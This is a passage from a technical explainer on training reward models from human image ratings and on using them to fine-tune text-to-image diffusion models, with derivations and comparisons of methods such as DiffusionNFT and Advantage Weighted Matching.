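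### From ratings to a reward

When raters mark images as good or bad, the squared error that Lee and colleagues used trains the reward model to predict the share of raters who would mark an image good. If seven of ten raters mark an image good, and good counts as 1 and bad as 0, the total squared error of a prediction $r$ is $7(1-r)^2 + 3r^2$, which is lowest at $r = 0.7$. This share lies between 0 and 1 and can serve directly as a weight in training. The same loss also works for ratings on a scale.

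Choices between two images need another loss, because no single image has a number attached to it. The standard one comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring $x_w$ to $x_l$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big( r_\phi(x_w, c) - r_\phi(x_l, c) \big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

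Training minimises the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the choices people made:

$$L_{\text{BT}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(c, x_w, x_l)} \Big[ -\log \sigma\big( r_\phi(x_w, c) - r_\phi(x_l, c) \big) \Big].$$

Suppose the reward model gives image A a reward of 1.2 and image B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push 2.7 times as strong. For ties, Kirstain and colleagues set the target probability to 0.5 for each image, which pulls the two rewards together.

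This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added can differ between prompts because each comparison involves a single prompt. Bradley–Terry rewards are therefore fixed only up to a constant per prompt, and a reward of zero has no particular meaning. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, for example, the average reward ranges from −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 10.55 for Kolors, a newer model.

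This may partly explain an odd result in Liang and colleagues' paper. PickScore's rewards had a correlation of only 0.01 with human ratings of plausibility, compared with 0.69 for the network trained on those ratings. People may well care little about plausibility when they choose between two images, but the test also compared rewards across different prompts, and PickScore was trained only to compare images made from the same prompt.

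The missing zero point matters when training multiplies a loss by the reward. With rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, image A counts six times as much as image B. Adding 5 to both rewards reduces that ratio to about 1.2. Subtracting 1 from both gives B a negative weight, so training pushes the model away from it. All three versions fit the human choices equally well, so the rewards need a transformation that removes the arbitrary constant.

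One option is to use $e^{r/\alpha}$ and divide by the sum over all samples of the same prompt, so that the constant cancels. This is the same exponential that appears in the ideal solution of the fine-tuning problem. The more common option in recent work is to standardise. For each prompt, one generates a group of samples, subtracts the group's mean reward $m_c$ and divides by its standard deviation $s_c$:

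$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m_c}{s_c}.$$

Four images with rewards of 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.1 get the values 1.44, 0.24, −0.36 and −1.32. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, describe methods that use such values directly as weights, including the negative ones. DiffusionNFT, an online method that trains the model towards high-reward samples and away from low-reward ones, first maps them to a range from 0 to 1:

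$$w_i = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{clip}\!\left( \frac{A_i}{A_{\max}},\, -1,\, 1 \right).$$

With $A_{\max} = 5$, the value that Ban and colleagues use, the four images get weights of 0.64, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.37, where 0.5 is neutral. However, standardising can give four poor images of one prompt the same weights as four excellent images of another.

An absolute scale keeps that information, and it may produce a better reward model for other reasons too. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu, Gao and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from 1 to 5 and another on choices between two images. Both started from the same vision-language model and used images from the same pool of generators. The model trained on ratings learned to output a probability for each of the five ratings, and its reward was the average rating weighted by those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.3 for a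 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.2 for a 5 give a reward of 3.9.

Fine-tuning on the reward learned from 1-to-5 ratings produced better texture and fewer artifacts than fine-tuning on the reward learned from pairwise choices. Xu, Gao and colleagues think this is because a rating records how good an image is, not just which of two is better. However, they support the claim with side-by-side samples, and the two rating tasks had different instructions. Raters in the pairwise task were told to put matching the prompt first, while the five-point ratings covered only visual quality and realism. The result is a good reason to try rating scales, but it doesn't establish that they work better than pairwise choices.

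### Reward models from ImageReward to 2026

ImageReward came out in April 2023 as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation. It builds on BLIP, an earlier network for images and text. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained it on the 136,892 ranked pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and froze part of the network because training overfitted quickly. On 6,399 new comparisons, ImageReward agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other, while CLIP agreed 54.8% of the time. The same paper introduced ReFL, a method for training a diffusion model on the reward's gradient.

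PickScore followed a month later. The Human Preference Score (HPS) series also began in 2023. The dataset for its first version contained about 25,000 choices by users. The dataset for HPSv2 contained 798,000 comparisons by annotators, and the one for HPSv3 contained 1.17 million. Ma and colleagues tested all these reward models on four sets of human choices.

| Reward model | Built on | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
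|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without rating data | – | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS | CLIP | 61.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The older models tend to do best on data collected in the same way as their training data. HPSv3 scores highest on every test set in the table, but its margin over the 2023 models is tiny on the ImageReward set, probably because the raters for that set agreed so little.

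Most of HPSv3's advantage on HPDv3, the newest set, seems to come from its larger network. Trained under the same conditions, a CLIP version reached 63.5% on this set, a vision-language model with 2 billion weights reached 66.3%, and one with 7 billion reached 76.9%. Ma and colleagues also changed the loss. Their network outputs a mean and a spread for each reward, so it can represent uncertainty about pairs that the annotators may have mislabelled. This change added 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic.

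A reward model that accurately predicts human choices may still be poor at checking whether an image matches its prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* tested this by pairing one image with a correct and an incorrect description. When the descriptions differed in the position of objects, PickScore chose the correct one 50.6% of the time, about chance. HPSv3 reached 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model not trained on preferences, reached 97.0%. On a test of how objects and attributes combine, Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.4% and HPSv3 66.9%.

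The paper concludes that training on preferences damages abilities that the network already had. The comparison is imperfect because Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL as their starting point. However, the paper also reports the same loss in its own training runs with a smaller model, even when training could change only a small part of the network. When two images differ in both style and content, a network can predict many choices from style alone.

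The proposed remedy is to add pairs with the same image but different prompts, much as Lee and colleagues did with their wrong prompts. Existing datasets of questions about images supply such pairs without new human ratings. Fine-tuning with the resulting reward model gave GenEval scores 5.5% higher on average than fine-tuning with competing reward models, including HPSv3, which was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

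Reward models have kept growing in 2026. Ban and colleagues' model has 27 billion weights and was trained on about five million votes from Arena, a public website where people compare the outputs of two unnamed models. Other reward models output written reasons before a verdict. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that such a model with 8 billion weights predicts human preferences on three benchmarks better than every open reward model that outputs only a number, and comes close to GPT-5.

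### Getting by with fewer ratings

More ratings help, but with diminishing returns. When Xu, Liu and colleagues increased ImageReward's training set from about 1,000 prompts to 8,000, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.1%. Ban and colleagues measured the effect on the fine-tuned image model. With a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs, an AI judge preferred the fine-tuned model to the base model in 53.7% of comparisons. The figure was 60.7% with 100,000 pairs, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. The reward models trained on fewer pairs were snapshots from a single training run that used 1,024 pairs per update, so the 10,000-pair model had received only about ten updates. Training repeatedly on the same 10,000 pairs might do better than 53.7%. Each figure also comes from a single run.

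Careful selection can matter more than quantity. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked for the most useful pairs in a later version of Pick-a-Pic with about 850,000 pairs. Most of these pairs are close calls, where another person might well have chosen differently. The method, called FiFA, gives each pair a value:

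$$f = \big| r_\phi(x_w, c) - r_\phi(x_l, c) \big| + a \cdot \text{quality}(c) + b \cdot \log d(c).$$

The first term is the gap between the two PickScore rewards. The second is a language model's rating of the prompt, which is low for muddled or harmful prompts. In the third, $d(c)$ measures how far the prompt is from similar prompts in the dataset, so unusual prompts get a higher value. Yang and colleagues set $a = b = 0.5$, limited the number of pairs per prompt and kept the 5,000 pairs with the highest values.

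They then trained Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the original model, with DPO. Training on the 5,000 pairs took 18.3 GPU-hours, including filtering, compared with 1,760 for the full dataset. In a test with 400 prompts, people preferred the model trained on the 5,000 pairs 54.8% of the time and the model trained on the full dataset 37.0%. In tests with the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, quality fell again when the selection grew beyond 5,000 pairs.

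The model trained on the full dataset also produced harmful images more often than the base model, even for prompts as simple as "a woman standing", while the model trained on the filtered pairs produced them less often. Pick-a-Pic's prompts come from real users and include sexual and violent requests, many of which are removed by filtering on the prompt rating.

FiFA reduces computation but not human effort, because PickScore had to be trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices before it could select the best 5,000. A team that starts without any ratings needs another approach, such as having a person rate the model's outputs during training.

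*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human ratings, one prompt at a time. In each round, the model generates 64 or 128 images. A person marks each one good or bad and picks the best of the good ones. A small network then learns a representation that places the good images close to the best one and the bad images further away. An image's reward is the similarity between its representation and that of the best image, and a policy-gradient update trains the diffusion model on these rewards. In the next round, the sampler starts from noise close to the noise that produced good images.

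The hardest test was the prompt "1 hand". The base model drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. This rose to 34.2% after 1,152 marks over nine rounds. D3PO, an earlier method that also uses live human feedback, had reached 33.3% with about 5,000 marks. Four other tasks took 512 marks each. Hiranaka and colleagues also tested having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt, with no training.

| Prompt | Base model | Rewritten prompt | HERO |
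|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
| A black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 75.0% |
| A narcissus and its reflection in a spring | 40.6% | 27.6% | 91.2% |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 99.5% |

For the train window, a better prompt accounted for almost all of the improvement. In the other three cases, it helped little or made results worse. Turning the marks into graded rewards also helped. On the narcissus task, the full method succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 78% for a version that gave good images a reward of 1 and bad images a reward of 0.

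These success rates are based on judgments by the same people who gave the feedback, and each run used a single prompt. Some of the learning carried over to related prompts. In the mountain task, one evaluator liked green scenery and another liked snow, and each model's images still reflected its evaluator's preference when the prompt changed to a hiker on a hilltop. In another run, a person trained the model to avoid nudity on one prompt, and the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

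## What reward-weighted training does to a model

Reward-weighted training multiplies each generated sample's denoising loss by its reward. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the distribution the model learns has an exact formula, and most of the method's strengths and weaknesses follow from it.

### The distribution that minimises the loss

Fix a prompt. Let $p(x_0)$ be the distribution of the generated samples, $r(x_0) \ge 0$ their reward, and $p_{\text{real}}(x_0)$ the distribution of real images, whose loss has the weight $b$. Written with log-likelihoods, the loss is

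$$L(\theta) = -\int \big[\, r(x_0)\, p(x_0) + b\, p_{\text{real}}(x_0) \,\big] \log p_\theta(x_0)\, dx_0.$$

The bracket is never negative, and its integral is $Z = \bar r + b$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Dividing by $Z$ turns it into a probability distribution:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x_0) = \frac{r(x_0)\, p(x_0) + b\, p_{\text{real}}(x_0)}{\bar r + b}.$$

Up to a constant, the loss equals $Z \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution is $p_{\text{new}}$. Without real data, $p_{\text{new}}$ is proportional to $r\,p$. If two images were equally likely before training and one has twice the reward, it ends up twice as likely as the other.

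Actual training uses the denoising loss instead of the log-likelihood, but the optimum is the same. Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy image $x_t$, each with its own noise $\epsilon$, and the network has to give a single answer for all of them. Under squared error the best answer is the average noise, and with weights it is the weighted average:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t, t) = \frac{\int m(x_0)\, p(x_t \mid x_0)\, \epsilon \, dx_0}{\int m(x_0)\, p(x_t \mid x_0)\, dx_0}, \qquad m = r\,p + b\,p_{\text{real}}.$$

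Dividing $m$ by $Z$ doesn't change this fraction, so an ordinary diffusion model trained on images drawn from $p_{\text{new}}$ would have the same best predictions at every noise level. The sampler relies only on those predictions, so the two models generate the same distribution of images. The argument also holds for any weighting of the noise levels, because it treats each level separately. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for flow matching.

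The formula applies to each prompt separately. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the real images had their own captions, so a prompt like "Two blue dogs in the forest" had hardly any real images to mix in. The real-data term must therefore have acted mainly through the network weights that all prompts share. This is consistent with their ablation, in which real data lowered FID but left the average reward unchanged.

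Reward weighting also gives some prompts more influence on training than others. If every image for one prompt gets a reward of 0.1 and every image for another gets 0.9, ideal training would leave both distributions unchanged, but the second prompt contributes nine times as much to the loss. A network with limited capacity will therefore fit difficult prompts less closely than those the base model already handles well.

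### A worked example

Suppose that 21% of a medical model's images are plausible, and that the reward model scores every plausible image 0.9 and every implausible one 0.1. The average reward is $0.21 \times 0.9 + 0.79 \times 0.1 = 0.268$, and the plausible images account for 0.189 of it. After one round of training, they make up $0.189 / 0.268$, or 71%, of the output.

| Training | Plausible images |
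|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| One round | 71% |
| One round with a real-data term, $b = 0.1$ | 79% |
| Two rounds, with new samples for the second | 96% |
| One round, with 1 added to every reward | 31% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of plausible to implausible images by 9, which is the ratio of their rewards. The second round starts from the 71% plausible images that the first round produced.

The real-data term helps here because the example assumes that all real images are plausible. With $b = 0.1$, the target distribution is 27% real data and 73% reweighted samples. If only 21% of the real images were plausible, adding the term would lower the plausible share from 71% to 57%.

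Adding 1 to every reward changes the two values from 0.9 and 0.1 to 1.9 and 1.1. Their ratio falls from 9 to 1.7, and most of the improvement disappears. A reward model trained on pairwise choices has an arbitrary zero point, so using its raw rewards as weights could give either result.

The example also assumes that the reward model is always right. Suppose instead that it wrongly gives a reward of 0.9 to a tenth of the implausible images. One round of training then gives 57% plausible images, and two rounds give 71%. More rounds never raise the share above 73%, because training increases the plausible images and the wrongly rewarded ones by the same factor. By that point nearly every image has a reward of 0.9, so the average reward is high even though more than a quarter of the images are implausible.

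### Other ways to set the weights

A common choice is to weight each sample by $e^{r/a}$, where $a$ is a positive constant. If the samples come from the base model, the optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\, e^{r/a}$, which is also the optimum for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $a$, so in principle both methods produce the same model. In the example, $a = 0.5$ gives 57% plausible images and $a = 0.2$ gives 94%.

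With exponential weights, the zero point of the rewards doesn't matter, but their scale does, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $a$. When the plain rewards are the weights, the zero point matters, and doubling every reward changes nothing if there is no real-data term.

Exponential weights come from reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal proposed for robot control in 2007. In their method, the new probability of an action is its old probability times the exponential of its scaled reward. Peng and colleagues' advantage-weighted regression (2019) first subtracts the average reward expected in the same situation. For a diffusion model, this means subtracting the prompt's average reward, which leaves each prompt's optimum unchanged but stops prompts with high average rewards from dominating the loss. Papers on diffusion use the name "reward-weighted regression"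 loosely. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies it to Lee and colleagues' method, whose weights are the plain rewards.

The simplest weights are 1 and 0. *RAFT* (2023), which works for both language and image models, generates $K$ samples per prompt with the current model and trains it only on the one with the highest reward. The model learns to produce in one try what best-of-$K$ selection would have picked from $K$ tries. The procedure then repeats with the improved model. With $K = 4$, the share of plausible images in the example rises from 21% to 61% after one round and to 98% after two.

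Only the order of the rewards matters in this method, so their zero point and scale have no effect. Sampling and training are separate stages, which saves GPU memory. Developers can also look through the selected images before training on them and may notice that the reward model gives high scores to something odd. However, when $K = 4$, three of every four generated images go unused.

### What a fixed dataset can't supply

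Like best-of-$n$ selection, reweighting can't add a kind of image that the base model never produces. In practice the limit is stricter, because training uses finitely many samples. If the base model produces a certain kind of correct image once in a thousand tries, a dataset of 500 samples has a 61% chance of not containing it. Neural networks generalise beyond their training samples, so a rare kind of image may still become more common along with similar ones, but the loss doesn't directly train for this.

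Uneven weights also shrink the dataset. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left( \sum_i w_i \right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are the same and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. In the example, 1,000 images with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 400.

Exponential weights can be far more uneven. If the rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the effective share of a large dataset is $e^{-s^2/a^2}$. For 10,000 images, the effective number is about 3,700 when $a = s$, about 180 when $a = s/2$, and about one when $a = s/3$. It falls because a smaller $a$ moves the target further from the data. At $a = s/2$, the target's average reward is two standard deviations above the base model's, and only about 2% of the base model's images score that high. A developer who wants a large improvement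 from a fixed dataset therefore ends up training repeatedly on a small number of images. Lee and colleagues' first run, on the labelled images alone, overfitted with much less uneven weights.

Online training avoids much of this by taking several small steps. After each round the model draws new samples, in which previously rare images are common enough to learn from. Two rounds with exponential weights ideally give the same result as one round with $a$ halved, but each needs far fewer samples than that single round.

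### Repeated rounds and the loss of variety

Fan and colleagues worked out where online training leads. If the model learns the reweighted distribution perfectly in every round, then after $N$ rounds it generates

$$p_N(x_0) = \frac{w(x_0)^N\, p_{\text{base}}(x_0)}{Z_N},$$

where $w$ is the weight and $Z_N$ makes the probabilities add up to one. As $N$ grows, the whole distribution concentrates on the single image with the highest reward.

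Small differences in reward are enough to cause this loss of variety. Suppose two kinds of image are equally good and equally common, but the reward model gives one 0.90 and the other 0.88. After one round their shares are 50.6% and 49.4%. After 100 rounds the first is more than nine times as common as the second. Real training updates are much smaller than a full round, so the number of updates is little help in predicting how soon this happens. Variety could also be lost faster than the theorem predicts, because a kind of image that is missing from one round's samples by chance may not come back.

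Fan and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on the distance from the base model. They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one would have to move the images of one model, on average, to turn its distribution into that of the other. The distance itself is too hard to compute during training, but they prove an upper limit that depends only on the two models' predicted velocities:

$$W_2^2(p_\theta, p_{\text{base}}) \le e^{2L} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t, t) \big\|^2 \, dt.$$

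Here $L$ bounds how quickly the base model's velocity changes between neighbouring points. The limit can be very loose, since $L = 5$ already makes the factor in front about 22,000, so it gives little guarantee about the actual distance. It does suggest a penalty that is easy to compute, because all it needs is a frozen copy of the base model. With $v$ as the usual flow-matching target and $\gamma$ as the penalty's weight, the loss becomes

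$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, w(x_0)\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - v \big\|^2 + \gamma\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{base}}(x_t, t) \big\|^2 \,\Big].$$

In the first round, the penalty pulls the prediction towards $v_{\text{base}}$, which has exactly the same effect as adding $\gamma$ to every weight, because the samples come from the base model and $v_{\text{base}}$ is the average of the targets $v$ at each $x_t$. The optimum is therefore proportional to $(w + \gamma)\, p_{\text{base}}$. With plain rewards as weights and $\gamma = 1$, the worked example would reach 31% instead of 71%. In later rounds, the samples come from the fine-tuned model, but the penalty still pulls towards the base model, which counteracts the collapse.

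Fan and colleagues also give a formula for the distribution after any number of rounds with the penalty. It is less reliable than their other results because its proof assumes that a sample's probability falls exponentially with its loss. The formula also implies that the penalty has no effect in the first round, which contradicts the exact calculation.

The first test of the method used handwritten digits, with a reward for even numbers. The outputs lost their variety without the penalty. Adding it kept them varied but slightly lowered the reward. In a model that generates small photographs, with a reward for images that compress well, a larger penalty led to a lower final reward and a smaller distance from the base model.

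The largest test fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with LoRA on prompts such as "a cat in the sky". The reward was the CLIP similarity between each image and its prompt. Variety was measured as the average distance between the CLIP vectors of the generated images.

| Method | CLIP reward | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.69 | 4.78 |
| Online reward weighting | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| Online reward weighting with penalty | 35.46 | 4.21 |
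| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 |
| RAFT with penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |

The penalty recovered more than half of the lost variety in online reward weighting. It also raised the reward, although in theory a penalty should lower it somewhat. Perhaps the runs without the penalty became unstable before they got close to the optimum. The figures are averages over only 64 samples, and CLIP similarity was both the training reward and the test. RAFT did surprisingly badly here, barely raising the reward and losing the most variety.

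### Why negative weights are unstable

All the weights so far are zero or positive, so the model learns what to imitate but gets no direct signal to avoid anything. A weight of zero only removes a bad sample from training. Subtracting the average reward would give below-average samples negative weights, which seems like an easy way to add that signal.

The formula for the optimum then no longer gives a valid probability distribution. In the worked example, subtracting the average of 0.268 gives plausible images a weight of 0.632 and implausible ones a weight of −0.168. Multiplied by the images' shares, these weights become +0.133 and −0.133. A probability can't be negative, and the total is zero, so no distribution minimizes the loss.

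The same problem appears in each prediction. With a positive weight, the squared error is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the training target. A negative weight turns the bowl upside down, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the prediction moves away from the bad sample. The problem is worst at high noise levels, where $x_t$ contains almost no information about the clean image. Good and bad samples are mixed together there and their weights nearly cancel, so the formula for the best prediction divides by a number close to zero.

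Signed weights can still give the direction of a small update, but training has to draw new samples often and needs a separate way to stop the model from moving too far. Two methods from September 2025 handle this differently.

### Advantage Weighted Matching

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, keep the signed weights. For each prompt the model generates 24 images. An image's weight $A$, called its advantage, is its standardised reward, with the standard deviation taken over the whole batch. The loss is

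$$L_{\text{AWM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, A(x_0)\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2 + \beta\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t) \big\|^2 \,\Big].$$

Training moves the model's prediction towards an image's target if the image's advantage is positive, and away from that target if the advantage is negative. Training updates the model once on each batch, and the model then generates new images.

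The second term has the same form as Fan and colleagues' penalty. It gives the loss a minimum again wherever the average advantage at $x_t$ is above $-\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the value Xue and colleagues use, this should cover most cases. However, in their main experiments the reference $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a running average of the model's own recent weights rather than the base model, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from the base model.

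Xue and colleagues prove that, apart from errors caused by using finite sampling steps, a policy-gradient update points on average in the same direction as an update on the advantage-weighted denoising loss. But the policy gradient computes its training target from a slightly less noisy version of the image instead of the clean one. This target is right on average, but by their formulas its variance is about three times as large halfway through a 20-step sampling run, so the model needs more updates to make the same progress. Models they trained from scratch on small images with the higher-variance kind of target had consistently worse FID.

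For comparison they used Flow-GRPO, the online policy-gradient method, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The tasks were GenEval, rendering requested text legibly, and PickScore.

| Task | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up | Speed-up with Flow-GRPO's sampler settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.985 | 16.5× | 8.0× |
| Text accuracy | 0.89 in 416 GPU-hours | 0.92 in 22 GPU-hours | 19.1× | 23.6× |
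| PickScore | 23.01 in 956 GPU-hours | 23.11 in 28 GPU-hours | 34.7× | 10.5× |

The last column comes from earlier runs that used the same sampler settings as Flow-GRPO, so it is a fairer test of the loss. The PickScore speed-up falls from 35 times to about 10 times, so much of the larger figure comes from other choices, such as using fewer sampling steps and no classifier-free guidance. The speed-ups in this column are still large, at 8 to 24 times. On FLUX, a bigger model, the speed-ups were 8.5 times for text and 6.8 times for PickScore.

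### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT avoids negative weights. It treats the rescaled reward $r$, which is 0.5 for an average image for the prompt, as the probability that the image is good. This splits the current model's distribution $p$ into two imagined distributions. The positive one is proportional to $r\,p$, which is the optimum of reward-weighted training, and the negative one is proportional to $(1 - r)\,p$. With the rewards of the worked example, 71% of the images in the positive distribution would be plausible, compared with 3% in the negative one.

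Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the velocity predicted by the model that generated the samples. The loss combines it with the new prediction in two ways:

$$v_\theta^+ = (1 - \beta)\, v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^- = (1 + \beta)\, v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta,$$

$$L_{\text{NFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r\, \big\| v_\theta^+ - v \big\|^2 + (1 - r)\, \big\| v_\theta^- - v \big\|^2 \,\Big].$$

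At $\beta = 1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the new prediction and $v_\theta^-$ is its mirror image across $v_{\text{old}}$. Training on a bad sample moves the mirror image towards that sample, which moves the new prediction the opposite way. Both weights are positive, so there is always a best distance to move.

Expanding the squares shows how closely this resembles Advantage Weighted Matching. With $d = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$, the loss for one sample is

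$$\beta^2 \|d\|^2 - 2\beta\,(2r - 1)\; d \cdot (v - v_{\text{old}}) + \text{constant}.$$

The factor $2r - 1$ lies between −1 and 1 and acts as a signed advantage, so at $d = 0$ the two methods push the prediction in the same direction. But the term $\beta^2 \|d\|^2$ is the same for good and bad samples, and it always holds the new model near the old one. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best prediction is

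$$v^* = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{\beta}\, \rho\, (v^+ - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $v^+$ is the velocity of the positive distribution and $\rho$ is the average $r$ of the images that could lie behind $x_t$. At $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is the same result as reward-weighted training. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1, as they do when they want faster progress, aims ten times as far in the same direction.

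Zheng and colleagues update the old model gradually toward the new one. When they replaced it after every round, rewards rose quickly at first and then training collapsed. Very slow updates were stable but took too long, so they start with fast updates and slow them down during training.

DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because DiffusionNFT trains and tests the model without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the base model scores 0.63. Across four single-reward tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time.

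They also trained one model on five rewards together, and it reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy. It also outscored the base model with guidance on three automatic measures that were not among the training rewards. On ImageReward, for example, it scored 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the base model. These gains are better evidence than the single-reward results, in which the GenEval checker supplied both the training reward and the test, though they still involve no human raters.

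Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost immediately without the loss on negative samples. This is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' results, in which online training with only positive weights raised the reward considerably. The experiments differ in base model, reward and guidance, so any explanation is a guess. Perhaps positive-only training also pulls the model towards its average samples, including any flaws the sampler introduces, and these flaws build up over the rounds. With the negative term, an average sample has $2r - 1 = 0$ and exerts no pull.

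Another group has since reproduced part of these results. In *Flow-Factory*, Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026) implemented Flow-GRPO, Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT in one codebase and used each to train FLUX.1-dev on PickScore. The reward rose with all three methods, in about as many steps as with the original code. They didn't check the claimed speed-ups.

Both newer methods assume a model that predicts the velocity at a single moment. The fastest generators instead predict an average velocity over a long interval and need only a few steps. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to such models. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted several methods to them and found that the unmodified losses led to lower scores on GenEval2, a newer version of the benchmark. When the reward's gradient was unavailable or required too much computation, variants of DiffusionNFT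 generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, although each iteration sometimes required more computation.

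## Policy-gradient training on the same rewards

Reward-weighted training uses only the finished image. Policy-gradient training also uses the path of noisy samples through which the model produced the image.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. Black and colleagues define the state as the prompt, the step number and the current noisy sample $x_t$, and the action as the slightly less noisy sample $x_{t-1}$. The policy, or rule for choosing an action, is the model's distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$. The reward is zero until the last step, when it becomes $r(x_0, c)$. By contrast, reward-weighted training involves a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the whole image as the action.

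Splitting the process into steps helps because the sampler draws each step from a Gaussian with a known mean $\mu_\theta$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The log-probability of a step is therefore

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\left\| x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Training never needs the likelihood of the finished image. The average reward over images equals the average reward over paths, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Using $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, the gradient of the average reward becomes

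$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

The starting noise drops out of the gradient because its distribution doesn't depend on the weights. The reward appears only as a number, so it can come from a person, an object detector or a program that measures file size.

At each step, the sampler computes $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t z$ with random noise $z$, so the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $z / \sigma_t$. If the final image receives a high reward, training moves the mean towards the noise the sampler added. Most of that noise was unrelated to the reward, and the unrelated part cancels only when averaged over many samples.

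Subtracting a prompt's average reward from each reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction. Black and colleagues compute the advantage $A$ by subtracting a running mean for each prompt and dividing by a running standard deviation.

The formula above holds only for samples from the current model, so each batch allows one update. To make several updates from a batch, one compares each step's probability with its value when the sampler drew it:

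$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}, \qquad \text{maximise } \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big( \rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A \big) \right].$$

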